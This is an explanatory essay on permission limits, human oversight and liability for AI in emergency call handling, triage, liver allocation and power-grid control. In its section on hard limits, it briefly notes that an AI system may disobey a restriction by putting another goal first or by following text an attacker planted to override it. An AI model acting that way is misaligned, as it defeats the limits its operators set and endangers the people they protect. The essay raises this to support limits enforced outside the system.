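# Permission limits and liability for AI in emergency response, triage and critical infrastructure

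## The decisions at issue and the terms used to describe them

Emergency call centres, hospitals and utilities now use artificial intelligence (AI) in work where a wrong decision can injure or kill. Software picks out key words from emergency calls, suggests how urgently a patient needs a doctor, and helps to manage the flow of power and water. Most of this software advises people, but some of it acts on its own. A permission limit is a restriction on what such a system may do, either at all or without a person's consent. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Permission limits affect liability because they help determine who was in a position to prevent the harm, which courts consider when someone sues.

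### Three settings

The most recent figures are for call centres. In the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, which Carey reported in *Survey* (2026) in December, 42% of centres answering 911 (the North American emergency number) were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that were only evaluating AI, so the share using it on live calls must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

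AI already does roughly those tasks. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists examples as of March 2025, including Nashville, which has transcribed calls in real time since June 2024, and several centres that translate calls live instead of bringing in an interpreter. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

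AI speaks to the public most freely on non-emergency lines. At a centre in Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant handles up to 40% of calls to the administrative lines, according to CISA. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported in October that Boulder's police had chosen an agent called "Ashley" for their non-emergency line. A regional centre in Massachusetts planned a phased start, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Salt Lake County's call volume helps explain the appeal. Its centre receives about 850,000 calls a year, about 600,000 of them non-emergency. Officials told KSL, in *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*, that some 70% of the non-emergency calls are routine questions, such as office hours or how to file a police report. That is about 420,000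 calls, or about half the centre's total. The centre planned to start using its AI agent on 4 December 2026.

Since autumn 2023, New Orleans has used an AI agent to answer some 911 calls about car crashes that have already been reported. Each crash in the city brings 20 or more calls, the 911 director Karl Fasold said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. According to *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), published by the Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the service, the agent answers only when responders already know about a crash, every operator is busy, and a new call arrives from within 200 metres of the scene. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that accident. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. After a "yes", the agent explains that the service knows about the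 crash, asks anyone who was involved or has more to report to stay on the line, and tells other callers that they may hang up. The district records every call, and its compliance team audits how the agent handles them.

Government Technology reports that every caller within 200 metres goes straight to the agent. The district says the agent answers only when no call-taker is free. The district's account is the better guide, and Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) supports it. The gain is modest. Fasold told Government Technology that the tool saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, at an agency about 40% short of full staffing.

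In hospitals, the decision at issue is triage, which means ranking patients or calls by urgency when not all can be served at once. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI within their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier, but the most common use was predicting how inpatients would fare. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* reports that most AI tools for emergency departments are still in research, pilot or validation phases, although deployment is speeding up and staff training lags behind it. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* describes a system piloted in nine Shanghai emergency departments. The software takes a patient's vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the patient's stated complaint, and recommends one of four urgency levels to the triage nurse. Ambulance crews make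 a similar judgement when they decide how fast to drive and which hospital to go to, and a risk score can inform either decision.

Utilities depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and signals. OT was acting automatically decades before the present wave of AI. When a grid suddenly loses a large power station, its frequency falls, and if it falls past a set value, relays disconnect blocks of customers almost at once. This is a form of load shedding, which means deliberately cutting some customers' electricity to keep the rest of the grid running. No person approves the disconnection at the time because no one could respond fast enough. The relay follows a fixed rule that engineers can write down and test in advance, whereas a machine-learning model has no such short rule to inspect. The model may forecast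 demand, flag a pump whose vibration suggests a worn bearing, or propose settings for an operator to enter. Governments have begun to issue guidance on the further step of letting the model change those settings itself. A single figure for AI adoption by utilities would be of little use if it combined forecasting with control.

### The ladder of authority

All of these systems are part of a decision loop, the repeated cycle of sensing a situation, choosing an action, acting and sensing the result. They differ in how much of the loop the machine performs and at what point a person is involved. Engineers and lawyers often picture these arrangements as a ladder. In the version below, the ambulance and waterworks examples are illustrations, and the other three describe systems that agencies or hospitals have used.

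| Rung | The machine's part | The person's part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Presents facts | Judges and acts | Software in Hamilton County, Tennessee, detects key words in a 911 call and alerts a supervisor |
| Recommend | Proposes a choice | Decides and acts | The Shanghai system suggests an urgency level to a nurse |
| Act after approval | Prepares an action and waits | Approves or refuses | A program fills in an ambulance assignment and sends it once a dispatcher confirms |
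| Act unless stopped | Acts at once | Watches and can intervene | A controller adjusts pump speeds at a waterworks while an operator watches and can switch to manual |
| Act alone | Acts at once | Reviews afterwards, if at all | The New Orleans agent handles a repeat call about a crash |

Two of these rungs have common names. "Act after approval" is called "human in the loop", and means the system does not act until a person approves the action. "Act unless stopped" is called "human on the loop", and means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If that person is distracted or away from the desk, the first system does not act, but the second carries on.

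The New Orleans agent belongs on the top rung because it answers only when every operator is already on a call, so by design no call-taker is free to supervise the conversation. Its safety therefore has to depend mainly on how little it can do.

A system's rung is therefore a poor measure of its danger. An agent that acts alone but can only ask one question and pass on one message may endanger fewer people than a triage tool that only makes recommendations, if nurses usually follow them. The official rung also doesn't always match how staff use a system on a busy shift. Triage nurses have three to five minutes to weigh a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. A nurse who is short of time and accepts every suggestion has in effect moved the software to a higher rung.

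### Permission scope and hard limits

Permission scope is the set of actions, equipment, data and time for which a system has been given authority, whereas the ladder describes how a person takes part. In New Orleans the scope covers one type of incident, a radius of 200 metres and the minutes when no operator is free. Fasold told Axios that a mistake by AI on the city's 311 line for non-emergency services is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", but that on 911 someone could die and the agency will never take that chance. The crash agent does answer 911 calls, which is consistent with Fasold's position only if its scope is so narrow that it never really handles an emergency.

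Whether a scope holds depends on what enforces it. A developer can give an AI system an instruction such as "never open this breaker", and the system will usually comply. But compliance then depends on the same software that the instruction is meant to restrain. The system may misread the situation, wrongly put another goal ahead of the instruction, or follow text that an attacker has planted to override it. A hard permission limit is a bar on an action that is enforced outside the AI system, so the system cannot take the action whatever it concludes. The operator might give the AI an account with no authority to send commands to the breaker, or install a separate controller that rejects those commands. Many industrial plants also have a safety system, which is separate equipment whose only job is to bring a process to a safe state when a set limit is crossed.

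Salt Lake County's plan has both a hard and a softer limit. The centre's director, Ivan Whitaker, told KSL that the AI would work only on the non-emergency lines and that anyone who dials 911 would reach a trained dispatcher. If the phone system never connects 911 calls to the agent, that is a hard limit, and no error in the agent's reasoning can breach it. The softer limit applies when people call a non-emergency line in an emergency, as sometimes happens. The agent is supposed to recognise the emergency and transfer them. Whitaker described it as "set very sensitive" for this purpose, but the transfer still depends on how the agent interprets what the caller said.

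A hard limit could not easily replace that second safeguard. A limit imposed from outside the system works well against actions that someone can name in advance, like opening a breaker or cancelling an ambulance. It cannot make the system notice that a caller asking about office hours is short of breath. A rule that sends every caller who says "chest" or "breathe" to a person can still help, but it will miss callers who describe the same symptoms in words that are not on the list.

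### Why these settings are hard

In most office work, where waiting is safe, the cautious response to an uncertain machine is to make it stop and wait for a person. A safe state is the condition a system falls back to when it fails. For a lift or a factory press, standing still is usually safe. A 911 line has no equivalent, because an unanswered call is itself a failure. Nor does a grid whose frequency is falling, because doing nothing can black out a region. Shedding load deliberately cuts power to some people so that the rest can keep it.

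Scarcity makes these decisions harder. In a survey of 1,379 emergency-centre staff cited in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 74% reported open positions. When every call-taker is busy, new callers wait in a queue. Government Technology's report on New Orleans calls that queue "blind" because call-takers cannot tell the twentieth report of a fender-bender from a stroke until they pick up. A stroke patient waiting in that queue would also be at risk if AI were kept off the line. Similarly, giving one caller an ambulance or hospital bed makes it unavailable to the next.

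Errors in triage can therefore do harm in both directions. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent than it is. The harm from under-triage is easy to see, as when a patient with internal bleeding is left in the waiting room. Over-triage gives a bed or a crew to someone who could have waited, which can delay care for another patient. This harm is harder to see because the decision looks prudent and nobody will connect the other patient's delay with it. Some of these harms are irreversible. For example, a stroke patient who waits too long can miss the period in which the stroke was treatable.

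The dangerous cases are also rare, which makes performance hard to judge. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent takes all of Salt Lake County's 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, and that one in every 1,000 conceals a real emergency. There would be 600 hidden emergencies a year. An agent that missed 5% of them would miss 30, and some of the people involved might die. If it made no other mistakes, it would still handle 99.995% of its calls correctly. A trial of 2,000 calls would contain about two hidden emergencies, far too few to reveal the problem.

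Edge cases are harder still. These are rare situations that the system's design, training or testing did not cover well. In New Orleans, one might be a second collision a hundred metres from the first. A witness to the second crash who is asked about "the accident" at a nearby corner could honestly answer "yes" and hang up. The request to stay on the line with further information guards against this only if the witness realises there are two crashes.

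### Where people disagree

People disagree about which decisions, if any, should stay with humans however good the software becomes. A common example is choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. Some argue that a person should make that choice because someone must be able to answer for it to the family. Others would let a machine act within limits that engineers have tested, because patients come to harm while waiting for an overstretched human to decide.

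Human approval, which looks like a compromise between the two camps, helps only if the approver catches the machine's mistakes. Approvers may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Whether approval helps may depend on details such as how much time the approver has and what the screen shows. It also depends on how reliable the systems are, especially in rare cases, where there is the least evidence.

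An injured patient or a business that lost power might seek compensation from the provider (the organisation that makes or sells an AI system) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its work). Negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, requires the victim to show that one of them was careless. In a true edge case, perhaps nobody was, and the victim bears the loss. Strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless, would let the victim recover that loss. Critics argue that it could also deter a short-staffed 911 centre from using a tool that would have saved more people than it harmed.

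## The case for decisions that must stay with people

Some people would keep certain decisions away from machines even if the machines made fewer mistakes than any doctor or dispatcher, so improving the software would not address their objection. The classic statement of this view is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, an early chatbot.

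### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing, according to Just Tech's short summary of the book. Deciding is a computation that a programmer can ultimately write down, while choosing comes from judgment, which can consider things that can't be quantified, such as emotion. In an emergency department, estimating which of two patients is more likely to survive an operation would be deciding, and settling whether that patient should go first when the other has waited longer and is in more pain would be choosing.

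Weizenbaum objected to the grounds on which a computer would act, and did not claim that its intelligence had a limit. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and took it to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum pointed to a passage conceding that he could see no way to limit the intelligence a computer might reach. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes the book as saying that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in place of a judge or psychiatrist, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

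McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" some disorders too, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as objects. This is a serious objection in psychotherapy, where the relationship is a large part of the treatment, but it carries less weight in an emergency, because an unconscious casualty doesn't know whether a person or a machine ranked them. An earlier worry of Weizenbaum's, from 1972 and also in Berry's paper, is more relevant to emergencies. He worried that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has a basis for challenging it.

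### Who answers for the outcome

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually blame a machine's maker or operator because one of them could have foreseen and controlled what it did. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways neither could have predicted, so blaming either seems unfair. In 2007, Robert Sparrow similarly argued that the programmer and commanding officer of an autonomous weapon may both lack control over its choice of target, and that punishing the weapon would be meaningless.

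A responsibility gap does not by itself justify a ban. Matthias himself thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, and a legislature can make a company pay for harm without finding anyone to blame. But people who want some decisions reserved for humans think that when the decision was to let someone die, the bereaved family is owed more than money. They think it is owed a person who made the decision, can explain it, and could lose a licence over it.

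Putting a person in the process does not guarantee human control, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but does not control the outcome. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A highly autonomous system could satisfy both conditions, and the paper explicitly states that more autonomy can go together with human control. Its account therefore supports requirements for how a system is built and staffed more readily than it supports a list of forbidden decisions.

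Professional bodies have mostly dealt with the problem by insisting that the clinician stays accountable. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the software assists doctors and does not replace them. The American Nurses Association, in a 2022 position statement, called such technology an adjunct to a nurse's knowledge and skill, and held nurses accountable for their practice even when the technology fails. This formally settles who is responsible, but it may do so unfairly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked the relevant knowledge and capacity can be unjust and hard to enforce in court. A nurse who has three minutes to decide and a score with no explanation may be in that position.

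### Five candidates for a reserved list

There are four common reasons to reserve a decision for people. The harm may be irreversible. The decision may rest on a value choice, which no further facts would settle. The affected person may have a right to hear a reason and to appeal. Or the machine may be too unreliable, which is the only reason that weakens as systems improve.

Some decisions will remain irreversible however good AI becomes, but irreversibility alone cannot justify banning AI from making them. Permanent harm is a reason to give the decision to whoever makes the fewest mistakes, and one day that may be the machine. Because an appeal after the event comes too late, any check has to come before the act.

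Decisions to withhold or withdraw life-saving care depend most heavily on a value choice. A model might forecast that a patient on a ventilator has a one-in-twenty chance of going home after six more months in intensive care, but no forecast can determine whether that chance is worth those months. The patient has the best claim to decide that or, if the patient can't, whoever speaks for the patient does.

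People can easily lose sight of a choice once someone has turned it into a prediction. UHN Research's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes an experimental "committee" of AI agents, in roles such as surgeon and social worker, that judged whether patients should join a liver transplant waiting list. Researchers tested it on records from a database of about 8,400 past candidates. The agents had to answer a factual question: whether a transplant would probably improve survival at six months or one year. Facts alone can't determine whether a year is the right period to consider.

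**Classing a casualty as beyond help.** After a bombing or a train crash, responders may have to leave the worst injured and move on. Under START, a triage method common in the United States, they give a black tag to a casualty who does not breathe even after they open the airway. The responder applies this short formula in under a minute, with no time for reasons or appeals. Whoever wrote the method had already made the value choice about how slim a chance justifies moving on. So a ban on machines making this classification at the scene would rest mainly on their unreliability.

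That unreliability could be unusually hard to detect. A casualty left untreated will usually die, and the death then seems to confirm the tag. A system trained on such records would count some of its worst errors as successes, and its measured accuracy could rise while it kept making them.

**Refusing to send help.** Whether a caller is having a heart attack is a question of fact, so reliability is again the main concern. But callers, unlike unconscious casualties, can argue. Appealing is easy if the caller only has to ask for a person, and the New Orleans crash agent comes close to this, because any answer except "yes" returns the caller to the human queue. An agency could let software send an ambulance but leave every refusal to a dispatcher. This would increase over-triage, and crews would make more unnecessary journeys.

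**Disabling a safety system.** An AI controller should not be allowed to switch off the equipment that would shut down an overheating reactor vessel, because AI is unreliable and the harm could be irreversible. The decision involves no contested value, and no individual is waiting for a reason. Governments already advise operators not to let language models make safety decisions. This ban should be among the last to be lifted, even if the controller performs well in tests. The safety system is there to catch the controller's mistakes, including ones nobody has imagined, and a controller that can disable it has removed the check on itself. Well-run plants restrict their own engineers' power to bypass such equipment for the same reason.

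**Choosing which districts lose power or water** is a value judgment. A utility might protect the district with the hospital, spread the cuts evenly, or spare the factories whose closure would cost most. Engineers can predict the consequences of each policy, but engineering alone cannot determine which is best. Residents are also owed a reason for the choice, and they can demand it at a public hearing months before any shortage. Automatic load shedding can make the cuts without a person acting at that moment, but people need to keep control over the list of who is disconnected first.

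### A formula that already ranks patients

The United Kingdom uses a formula to allocate many donated livers. Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, which began in March 2018, the formula ranks most adults on the waiting list whenever a suitable liver becomes available. The scheme covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of the total. Doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose who receives the rest, which come from donors whose hearts had stopped, according to the charity British Liver Trust. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that by September 2025 surgeons had transplanted 2,389 livers into patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer whom the scheme had selected by name.

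For each patient a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. One statistical model estimates how long the patient would live without a transplant, and another how long with this liver. Both look only five years ahead:

*Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant*

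The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If it is declined, the next patient on the ranking gets it.

*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, explains that the score's five-year limit works against younger patients, even though they have the most years to gain. A 30-year-old who might live another 40 years with a new liver gets credit for at most five of them. Almost every group is expected to survive about four and a half of the five years after a transplant, so expected survival with a transplant hardly affects the ranking. The score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and younger patients tend to survive longer without one.

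In modelling based on patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit, patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe disease on standard measures. The formula's median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, the medians were almost equal, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The median score was 1,317 for the older patients and 706 for the younger ones. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), liver charities quoted the same work's finding that the predicted benefit for older patients, even those not yet ill enough to meet the usual criteria for listing, exceeded that for many younger patients with highly urgent disease.

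Waiting times also shifted against younger patients. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The formula put younger patients at a disadvantage but did not shut them out, though some critics overstated the problem. One liver specialist told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes.

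The scheme can also be defended. Death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups after it began, and some people might value an equal chance of surviving the wait more than equal waiting times.

### Choosing a rule and applying it

People, not a machine, chose this rule. According to the British Liver Trust, the health service considered three goals, which were to give each liver to the sickest patient, to the patient likely to live longest afterwards, or to the patient who would gain most from the transplant. Each goal would favour a different patient. Officials chose the third, and this is the sort of choice that Weizenbaum wanted to reserve for people.

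They chose the five-year limit with much less care. Five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer records were not, Narayanan and colleagues report, and a patient group had warned in 2015, well before the launch, that the limit would disadvantage younger patients. The service has also described the scheme's purpose inconsistently. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aim as placing each organ with the patient most likely to benefit. But when the BBC asked about younger patients, the service's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, defended the scheme as a way to transplant "those who are most in need", which is the first goal (need) and not the third (benefit). Requiring people to choose the rule does little good if they don't notice which parts of it are choices.

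A contributor to BMJ's blogs argued that allocation algorithms are useful partly because they oblige people to state their values and how much each should count. The UK's old liver allocation system left much of this to each centre, where nobody could have measured a national age gap caused by a single line of arithmetic. Once the rule was explicit, outsiders could test it. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, criticised results that no doctor would have believed. The original formula predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so for the first three years cancer patients rarely got a liver through the score. Officials had revised the formula in October 2022. The following May, after a committee discussion, they set one factor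 to zero, whether the patient was already in hospital, although it was statistically significant. They were able to control the rule in this way without having to approve each allocation.

Letting an algorithm apply a rule is easier to defend, but it leaves patients whom the rule fits badly without recourse. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and a rare liver complication, discovered by accident that the score existed. Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on the Financial Times investigation, report that no doctor could override it, that she could not appeal, and that when she asked for an explanation she was repeatedly told she would not understand. The models are ordinary regressions, and she worked out how the score treated her with a public web calculator that a surgeon's team had built. The institution's refusal to give her a reason had little to do with the technology.

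Where doctors kept some discretion, patients valued it. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft of an official review, calls the livers that centres allocate themselves a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease usually diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. Doctors had used those livers to make up for long waits under the score. The charity endorsed the review's proposals for a simpler score that reflects need and does not use age without adjustment, a tool for calculating scores, and an appeals process. It also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had not been made. That December, the service's medical director announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation (Manas, 2025).

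### The cost of a ban

The main objection to reserving decisions for people is that more people could die. Suppose dispatchers wrongly refuse an ambulance to 30 of every 10,000 callers who need one, and a machine would wrongly refuse 20. Keeping the decision with dispatchers then leaves ten more callers without an ambulance, and a principle about human judgment would be hard to justify to their families.

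The liver scheme gives the objection some support. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, with no loss of survival after transplant. This is weak evidence that the formula outperformed doctors, because the scheme also replaced regional allocation with a national list, which Narayanan and colleagues suspect may account for some of the gain. The longer record is less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the years since, which include the pandemic, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%.

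Defenders of reserved decisions can accept the numbers and still reply that "better" depends on a measure, and that choosing the measure is part of what they want to reserve for people. A formula that maximises survival over five years may do worse than a doctor at maximising survival over forty. Defenders can add that a doctor could still see the machine's forecast, since only delegating the decision would be banned. How much of the benefit remains would then depend on how well people use the forecast.

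Supporters of keeping these decisions with people can also point out that medicine already accepts some deaths because it matters who decides. Doctors do not force a transfusion on a competent adult who refuses one, even when it would save the patient's life. This comparison works well for withdrawing care, where the principle protects the choice of the same person it may harm, but it works badly for ambulance dispatch. A caller who dies because a dispatcher made a mistake that a machine would have avoided never asked for a human decision, and would probably have preferred the ambulance.

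## The case for letting machines act alone within tested limits

People who would let machines act alone argue that software should have the authority to send help if it reaches more of the people who need it than dispatchers do, and should lose that authority if it does worse. They would grant permission one task at a time, based on measured results, and only for the conditions those measurements covered. They would also compare the software with whatever would otherwise handle the calls, which at three in the morning may be one tired dispatcher with six callers waiting.

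### Machines that already decide

When someone collapses in a station or gym, a bystander can stick the two pads of an automated external defibrillator to their chest, and the device measures the heart's electrical rhythm. It charges only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can correct, chiefly ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers and pumps no blood. Most models then tell the bystander to press a button, while fully automatic ones give a warning and deliver the shock themselves. If the device detects no such rhythm, pressing the button does nothing, so a hard permission limit can bind people as well as machines. The bystander may be sure that the patient needs a shock, perhaps from watching films in which doctors shock a flat line, but a heart with no electrical activity doesn't respond to one.

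Automated defibrillators make mistakes. Under performance goals the American Heart Association set in 1997, a device should recognise at least 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation in a library of recorded rhythms and withhold the shock for at least 99% of normal rhythms. It could miss one in ten of those treatable cases and still pass. Few people object, because the usual alternative is a bystander who can't read a heart rhythm.

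Surgeons implant a smaller defibrillator in patients at high risk of cardiac arrest, and it delivers shocks without anyone's approval, sometimes while the patient is asleep. It can also shock a dying patient repeatedly in the last hours of life, because the heart's rhythm doesn't show whether the patient has declined resuscitation. Doctors handle this by agreeing with the patient beforehand to switch the shocks off, so that people, rather than the device, decide whether to prolong life.

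Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that contacts the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates how soon they could come dangerously close, and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots usually fly the manoeuvre, so the system doesn't act entirely alone, but they are supposed to follow its instructions. On 1 July 2002, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen, in southern Germany, to descend seconds before the system told them to climb. They kept descending. The crew of a cargo jet were also descending, as their own system had instructed, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now state explicitly that pilots must follow the system even when a controller tells them otherwise.

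On Japan's high-speed railways, seismometers detect the first, weaker waves of an earthquake and automatically cut the power to trains, which triggers their emergency brakes. At 100 kilometres from the source, the destructive waves arrive roughly 12 seconds after the first ones. That is too little time to consult a controller, and a false alarm only delays the passengers.

### Why the grid cannot wait for approval

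Protective relays disconnect a short-circuited power line in about a tenth of a second, before the current destroys equipment. Automatic load shedding must be nearly as fast.

The heavy rotors in conventional power stations turn in step with the grid's frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe. When a large station fails, the missing power comes at first out of the energy of the rotors that are still spinning, and they slow down. Engineers express that stored energy as an inertia constant, *H*, which is the number of seconds for which the rotors could supply the system's full rated power. Because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of the energy. That is where the 2 in the formula comes from:

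*Initial fall in frequency, in Hz per second = ΔP × f₀ ÷ (2H)*

Here *ΔP* is the missing power as a share of the system's rated power and *f₀* is the normal frequency. With a 20% deficit, a normal frequency of 50 Hz and an *H* of 4 seconds, the frequency falls at 0.2 × 50 ÷ 8 = 1.25 Hz per second. At that rate it would reach 49 Hz, the level at which relays in continental Europe start to disconnect customers, in 0.8 seconds. An operator would not have finished reading the alarm by then.

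The formula treats the whole grid as a single rotor and gives only the initial rate. It leaves out batteries and power-station controls that add power within seconds, and motors that draw less power as they slow, which would all make the frequency fall more slowly. It also leaves out the inertia lost with the failed station, which would make it fall faster. A 20% deficit is severe, and more likely in a region that has just split from its neighbours than in a large connected grid. But human approval is impractical even under milder assumptions. A 5% deficit would still cause a 1 Hz drop in 3.2 seconds, or in 1.6 seconds on a grid with half the inertia, as can happen when wind and solar power replace spinning generators.

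Great Britain relied on this kind of automation on 9 August 2019, when several generators went offline almost together after a lightning strike. Relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers, and the network companies reconnected all of them within 45 minutes.

The speed argument shows that a machine has to act, but not that the machine has to use AI, since a simple relay already acts without it. The argument is much weaker in an emergency department, where a triage nurse has a few minutes, or at a dispatch desk. The case for autonomy in those settings has to rest mainly on results.

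### What makes the older devices acceptable

A relay or a defibrillator has a narrow task and takes only a few kinds of measurement as input. Engineers know how it usually fails, such as when electrical noise triggers a shock, and can design around those failures. Its rules are fixed, so last year's test results still apply. It has also been used for decades. AI systems share these features to very different degrees. The table separates a learned model frozen after training, such as one that reads heart rhythms, from an agent that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions.

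| Feature | Relay or defibrillator | Frozen learned model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Often | Only if someone restricts its inputs and actions |
| Known failure modes | Mostly | Partly, since it can fail on inputs that look ordinary to people | Few, and an attacker can create new ones |
| Long testing | Decades of use | Possible on large sets of past cases | Difficult, because each new version needs fresh tests |
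| Fixed rules | Yes, and short enough to read | Fixed, but too complex to read | Written instructions, which it may not follow |

Fixed rules can also fail. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, relays shed load as designed, but the grid still collapsed. The rule was sound for the emergency its designers had in mind, but the underlying problem this time was excessive voltage, which disconnecting customers tends to raise further.

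The boundary between fixed rules and AI is also less sharp than it appears in the table. ACAS X, a newer family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, relies on a table of advice that a computer produced by optimising over a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft. But the table stays the same in flight, and its developers could test it in millions of simulated encounters before any airline used it. Developers could test a frozen model that reads heart rhythms in a similar way. An agent that holds open-ended conversations would be much harder to test, because nobody can list the conversations it might have.

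### Medicine without the doctor

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August, makes a bold case for autonomy in medicine, rejecting the common view that AI works best as a doctor's assistant. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and their coauthors argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose practice. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, a doctor who corrects it is likely to make the results worse. If they are right, requiring human approval would harm patients.

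Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. It cites a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. The trial had only 32 patients, but it involved real patients and a narrow task with a measurable goal. The essay acknowledges that its broader claims rest mostly on simulated consultations, and that doctors still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with atypical features. Two of the four authors have a financial stake in the outcome, since Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and the online clinic Curai Health, and Neal Khosla runs Curai.

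John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that people with chest pain would not want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Any such preference might change if the survival figures were good enough. Whyte's other reply, that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, is a stronger objection to the essay, because an emergency doctor also has to get a frightened patient to lie still, notice when the patient's account changes, and put in a chest drain.

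*Beyond autonomy*, an article that argues for AI as a teammate to doctors, cites a Stanford study that combined the AI agents that had performed best individually. The combined system reached the right diagnosis in 67.7% of cases, down from 77.4%. A hospital that wants to base an AI system's authority on its performance therefore has to test the complete system it will use, since good scores for the parts can mislead, but the result doesn't show that a doctor should approve every step.

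In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Goel (2026) reports that ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, has launched a programme called ADVOCATE to fund the development of autonomous AI agents for heart disease, with a path to regulatory authorisation in about three years. Goel, a doctor who opposes the plan, expects such agents to make real-time decisions about medication and triage.

### Granting authority in stages

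Utah has a working model of how a regulator might tie an AI's authority to its results, although it covers routine prescriptions, not emergencies. The state can temporarily waive a legal requirement so that a company can test AI under supervision. One such agreement lets Doctronic's software renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy; in the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards; and in the third, doctors check only a random sample. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances in any phase, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

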